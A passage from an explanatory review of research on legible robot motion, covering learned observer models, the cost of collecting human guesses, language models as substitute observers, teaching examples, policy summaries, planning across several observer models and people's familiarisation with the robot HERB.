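2. For one candidate goal, calculate each point's position relative to that goal. A neural network turns each position into a number for how strongly passing through it suggests the goal.
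3. Add up the numbers to get the goal's score.
4. Do the same for every other goal with the same network, then turn the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum.
5. Compare these probabilities with the observer's, and adjust the network to reduce the difference.

The fourth step has the same form as the standard observer model, but uses a learned score instead of the excess cost. Because the network processes one goal at a time, it can handle any number of goals without retraining.

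The observer's probabilities in the fifth step could be the shares of viewers who named each goal. Wallkötter and colleagues instead used four existing scoring functions as substitute observers, to test whether the method could learn them. They trained a network for each function on 100,000 random paths over 250 simulated tabletops holding two, three, five or six cubes. The table gives each network's accuracy, presumably the share of paths for which the network and the function agreed on the most likely goal.

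| Function that the network imitated | New paths, familiar tables | New arrangements of cubes | Four or eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues' viewpoint score | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Distance to the goal compared with the others | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method worked well on unfamiliar tables, but each network was tested only with the observer function used to train it. A network trained on one group of people could make large errors with another, and these results don't measure how large those errors would be.

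The design also can't represent some kinds of observer. The program adds up a path's points regardless of order, so a path gets the same score as its reverse. An observer who clings to a first impression would judge the two differently. The points are also evenly spaced, so they carry no information about speed. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative cues for reach-to-grasp motions*, found that timing differed significantly between human reaches made with and without the intention to communicate. If observers use timing as a cue, this network can't learn to do the same.

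### How many guesses it would take

The network needed about 10,000 paths to imitate Dragan and Srinivasa's score with 80 per cent accuracy. Another method, which learns from pairs of paths, needed about ten times as many. Wallkötter and colleagues consider 10,000 too many for people to label by hand, but note that training the network on each path more than once might reduce the number.

The cost depends on how many people must judge each path. The researchers paid 60 cents for four guesses in their comparison of scoring functions. At that rate, one guess for each of 10,000 paths would cost $1,500, and 80 guesses for each would cost $120,000. Single guesses are noisy, so the network would probably need more paths to reach the same accuracy, but the project still looks more feasible than the researchers suggest.

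A planner could learn from less data by keeping the standard formula and fitting only its parameters. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest such a hybrid when safety requires a model that people can analyse. For example, suppose 100 people watch the hand in the bottle scene travel 4 units straight towards A, and 62 of them name A. If people guess in proportion to their beliefs and have equal priors, α is about 4.

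But the same answers would also fit an α of 1 and a prior of only 0.18 for A. A second clip, in which the hand travels 4 units towards B, would separate the two explanations. With an α of 4 and equal priors, 38 people in 100 should name A, but with an α of 1 and the low prior, only 3 should. The variety of movements used to fit a model therefore limits how good it can be. Fitting also can't reveal a hypothesis such as "neither bottle" if the formula and the answer sheet both leave it out.

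### A language model in place of the viewers

Language models could supply guesses far more cheaply than people. *Theory of Mind Abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether they could judge how a human observer would perceive a robot's behaviour, including whether the observer would find it legible. The models did very well on plainly worded questions but became unreliable when the researchers added irrelevant or misleading details that should not have changed the answer.

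This weakness would matter more in a planner than in a survey. A planner searches many plans for the highest score, so it tends to find plans that the judge overrates, as Dragan and Srinivasa's program did when it kept widening the arm's swing. A language model that judges ordinary plans correctly could misjudge the unusual plans that an optimiser produces.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may resist such distractions. But a planner needs an observer model that makes the same mistakes as people. Participants in the earlier studies overlooked short cuts, favoured nearby goals and misjudged honest agents. A language model that avoided these errors would be better at recognising goals but worse at predicting what people believe. A useful test would be to show a model the clips from the comparison of scoring functions and check whether its guesses are distributed over the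 three objects as the 640 participants' guesses were, including for the reach designed to confuse viewers.

### Learning from a press of a button

In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) had a robot learn from people's reactions instead of relying on an observer model. Thirty people worked with a humanoid robot that reached for a button. Each person had to predict which button it would press, then press one of the same colour as soon as they felt confident. The robot varied its movement and gradually favoured the variations that helped the pair complete the task quickly and correctly.

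In *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*, Grizou explains that the robot's reward indirectly measures how soon a person recognises its intention. The reward included how long the person took to respond, whether they were right about the intention, how long the movement lasted and how jerky it was. Nobody had to specify what people find efficient or how much waste they tolerate.

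The robot's movements became more legible, but the person was also learning, and may have come to recognise even odd movements after seeing the same arm reach for the same buttons many times. Busch and colleagues therefore tested movements learned with one person on other people, and the movements were more legible to them too. Since these people had not practised with those movements, this is good evidence that the robot had learned something general.

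The method suits a robot that repeats a few movements beside cooperative people. It needs a person for every attempt, and a movement learned for one set of buttons doesn't transfer to reaching across a new table. SLOT-V, by contrast, requires a large collection of guesses at the start but can then score paths in new scenes. Learning from reactions is also harder in deception, because an opponent has no reason to give the kind of feedback that Cao and colleagues' agent relied on.

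### Examples for people who infer imprecisely

A designer who can't collect much data can still account for people not calculating like programs. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied this by showing people examples of how a simulated self-driving car drives. The examples were meant to teach people how the car weighs safety against efficiency, so that they could predict what it would do in new traffic.

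Their program modelled a learner who considers many possible objectives, each a set of weights on features such as distance from other cars, acceleration and turning. From 21,216 possible traffic situations, it chose those in which the car's best behaviour would most increase the learner's belief in the true weights. The learner finds out little by watching the car on an empty road, where cautious and aggressive cars behave alike, and much more by seeing whether it enters a gap when that requires cutting in front of someone.

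An exact learner rejects every objective under which the observed drive is not perfectly optimal. For this learner, the program needed only one example, because every wrong objective would have produced at least a slightly different drive. People can't see such slight differences, so Huang and colleagues also modelled learners who keep an objective if its best drive is close enough to the one they saw. They measured closeness in three ways:

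- how much reward the observed drive loses under that objective
- how far apart the two drives are on the road
- whether the two drives follow the same strategy, such as merging in front or merging behind.

The learner could reject an objective once the difference passed a threshold, or give it less weight as the difference grew. The two rules are equivalent when the difference is measured by comparing strategies, which leaves five approximate learners. The learner that reduces weight according to lost reward uses the Boltzmann rule from the standard observer model.

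The researchers first tested every set of examples on every simulated learner. Each learner did best with the examples made for it, but examples based on distance on the road worked well for nearly every learner. The exact learner succeeded with any set, even a random one.

They then recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 161. Each person saw one set of examples and then, in each of six new situations, chose which of four drives matched the car's style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted as a positive score if the answer was correct and a negative score if it was wrong.

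Most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one. The best, which used distance on the road and outright rejection, beat the exact model significantly (p = 0.025). The models based on lost reward did worst on average, though the effect of the distance measure was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

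The significant result is weaker than it looks because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models after seeing the scores, then used the same scores to compare it with the exact model. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. But distance on the road had already proved the most robust choice in the simulations, so its win was not a complete surprise.

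A further group of 28 people saw random examples. Examples chosen with the best approximate model did not work significantly better than these (p = 0.23), and those chosen with the exact model seemed to work worse. Huang and colleagues found that people who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to conclude that it always merged in front. They did worse on the missing strategy than people who had seen neither. This tendency, which none of the learner models allowed for, likely explains the results.

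The researchers therefore added examples until the set covered every strategy, and tested the new sets on 53 people. With full coverage, the best model's examples beat the original random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples were not significantly better than before (p = 0.159). The researchers also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage, F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but an F of 1.82 would give a p-value of about 0.18. The reported p-value would be right if 1.82 is a t-value. Either way, allowing for imprecision helped most after the researchers had watched people fail and corrected for that failure.

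### A summary for the wrong kind of learner

Huang and colleagues assumed that people infer an agent's objective and use it to predict the agent's actions. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). People might instead find a similar case among the examples and predict the same action, without inferring the objective.

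They built summaries for both kinds of learner. Each summary was a small set of situations with the agent's action in each. One task was to predict which of four drug treatments an agent would choose for a patient with HIV, and the other was to predict an agent's moves on a grid of coloured tiles. Each of 147 people saw one summary for one task and then predicted nine further actions. The table compares people's accuracy with that of programs that learned in either way. Random guessing would score 0.25 on the treatment task and 0.20 on the grid.

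| Task | Learner that the summary was for | Program that copies similar cases | Program that infers the objective | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Copies similar cases | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Treatment | Infers the objective | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | Copies similar cases | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | Infers the objective | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The programs did far better with summaries made for them. The same was true of people on the treatment task (p < 0.001). The mismatched summary reduced people's accuracy by about a quarter. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78 per cent of them described comparing similar cases, and only one person described inferring an objective.

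People may also have done better with the summary for copying partly because it was more varied. It showed 12 separate situations, while the other showed 4 sequences of 3 consecutive situations, which probably resembled one another more.

On the grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference. People's methods varied more there. 27 per cent described inferring the objective, 15 per cent described comparing cases, and the rest described no clear method. Those who described inferring the objective were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who described comparing cases, but even they did equally well with both summaries.

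Some people also used information that neither model included. For example, they thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it cared only about the colour of the tiles. Lage and colleagues suggest involving people directly in choosing the examples, because different people use different methods even on the same task.

### Planning for more than one observer

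If observers differ, a planner could keep several observer models and look for a plan that works across them. An average-case planner weights each model by its probability and chooses the plan with the best average result. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and chooses the plan whose worst result is best.

The two can disagree even with two observers. Suppose one observer considers only the two bottles, while the other also considers that the robot may be reaching for neither, as in the earlier illustration of wide swings. The planner assigns a 95 per cent probability to the first kind of observer. The table shows the probability that each observer assigns to the true goal.

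| Movement | Considers two goals | Also considers "neither" | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight reach | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mild swing | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Wide swing | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

The average-case planner chooses the wide swing, which makes most people almost certain but confuses one in twenty. The worst-case planner chooses the mild swing. If more than about 11 per cent of people considered "neither", the average-case planner would choose the mild swing too. Worst-case planning limits exaggeration here without a separate limit on cost, but only because the designer included the doubtful observer.

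Average-case planning makes sense for a robot that meets hundreds of people and can tolerate some misunderstandings. The worst case matters more when one misunderstanding could injure somebody. But if there is also a third person who isn't watching and gives each bottle a probability of 0.5 whatever the robot does, the worst result of both the straight reach and the mild swing becomes 0.5, and a worst-case planner has no reason to prefer the clearer movement.

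One solution is to compare each plan with the best available plan for the same observer, and choose the plan that minimises the largest shortfall across observers. The inattentive person's shortfall is zero under every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice. The largest shortfall is 0.12 for the straight reach, 0.08 for the mild swing and 0.63 for the wide swing, so the planner again chooses the mild swing.

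Planning for the worst case is easier to justify in deception, because an opponent may deliberately reason in the way that hurts the agent most. Suppose a feint lowers the probability that a trusting observer assigns to the true goal to 0.05, but raises it to 0.95 for an observer who expects feints. An ambiguous route leaves it at 0.5 for both observers. If 80 per cent of observers are trusting, the average probability under the feint is 0.23, so an average-case planner chooses the feint. A worst-case planner chooses the ambiguous route because the feint could raise the probability to 0.95.

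### One explanation for several people

Work on explanations has developed the idea of planning for a set of observers in more detail. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) considers a robot that explains a surprising plan by correcting a person's beliefs about the task. The robot may not know exactly what the person believes, so the researchers look for a conformant explanation, one that works for every belief the person might hold.

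For example, suppose a courier robot takes a 15-metre route through a courtyard because a 10-metre corridor is blocked and a 12-metre route leads through a locked door. The supervisor doesn't know about the blockage, and there is an 80 per cent chance that they know about the lock. If they do, the robot only needs to tell them about the blockage. Otherwise, they will still wonder why it didn't use the door. If the robot mentions both obstacles, the supervisor will see that the courtyard is the best route in either case.

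The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* defines the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the beliefs for which it works. The short explanation has a robustness of 0.8 and the long one 1, so a designer can accept a small risk of confusion in exchange for fewer words. The book also warns against working out a separate explanation for each possible belief, because an explanation made for one belief may not be consistent with the others. The planner instead searches for one set of corrections, using a single model annotated with what is uncertain.

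Legible motion is harder to make robust in this way. A robot can usually satisfy a second listener by adding a fact to what it says, but it can't make one movement both a wide swing and a mild one. When two observers need different movements, there may be no plan that fully satisfies both. A robot that can speak or display a message might therefore do better to state its goal when its observer models require different movements.

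Several recent planners use more realistic observer models but do not allow for several possible models. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) plan for an observer who sees only part of the situation, let the agent's goal change along the way, and test their method on benchmark problems. Yammanuru and colleagues assume that each observer's view is known, but they point out that the edges of what an observer can see may be uncertain, and that an adversary may hide where it is looking, which the robot would then have to infer.

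### Teaching people how the robot moves

A designer can also try to change the observer to fit the model. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tested whether people could learn what to expect from the robot HERB by watching it. They studied predictability, so people knew which object HERB would reach for and had to anticipate the path. Legibility also depends on the cost function that people expect, so changing that expectation should affect legibility too.

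Twenty-five people took a test, watched HERB reach for a bottle in 13 places on a table, and took the test again. For each question, they imagined how the arm would move, then picked the matching video from three or answered "none". Accuracy rose from 62 to 77 per cent (p = 0.004). It reached 84 per cent for positions seen in training, but did not improve for positions at the edge of the table that were left out of training.

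The researchers then made the robot's motion less natural by changing its cost function so that it moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, contrary to how people reach. Twenty-four new people scored 34 per cent before training, about the level of chance, and only 48 per cent afterwards. In questions where the more natural path was one of the choices, 48 per cent still picked it after training, while the share picking the path HERB would actually take rose from 29 to 43 per cent.

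In a follow-up with 25 people in each group, those who saw 21 examples did no better than those who saw 13, and those who saw 29 did worse. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people with more examples may have formed a general rule that was less accurate than their memory of particular cases, or that some of the added examples were confusing. The study doesn't show why the odd motion remained hard to predict. One plausible reason is that people already had expectations based on human arms, and a few videos were not enough to replace them with a cost function over seven joints.

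These conditions favoured learning. The researchers told people to study the motion, chose examples from a single task and arranged them from simple to complex. People may also have learned from the first test what to look for. Someone who merely shares a room with the robot would probably learn less. The designer of a robot with very unusual movements therefore can't rely on people getting used to it, and still has to find a cost function close to what people expect.

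Familiarity is also a problem for planners that learn from data. A model fitted to newcomers' guesses may be wrong for the same people a month later, when they know the robot better. The designer would have to collect new guesses from time to time or let the robot keep learning from people's reactions.

Knowing how a robot moves can also make people bolder. In a last experiment, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After watching its movements on video, they stood about 7 inches closer. Their average distance was almost exactly right for the path the arm would take, but 8 of the 16 stood too close. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it discourages people from trusting the robot too much.
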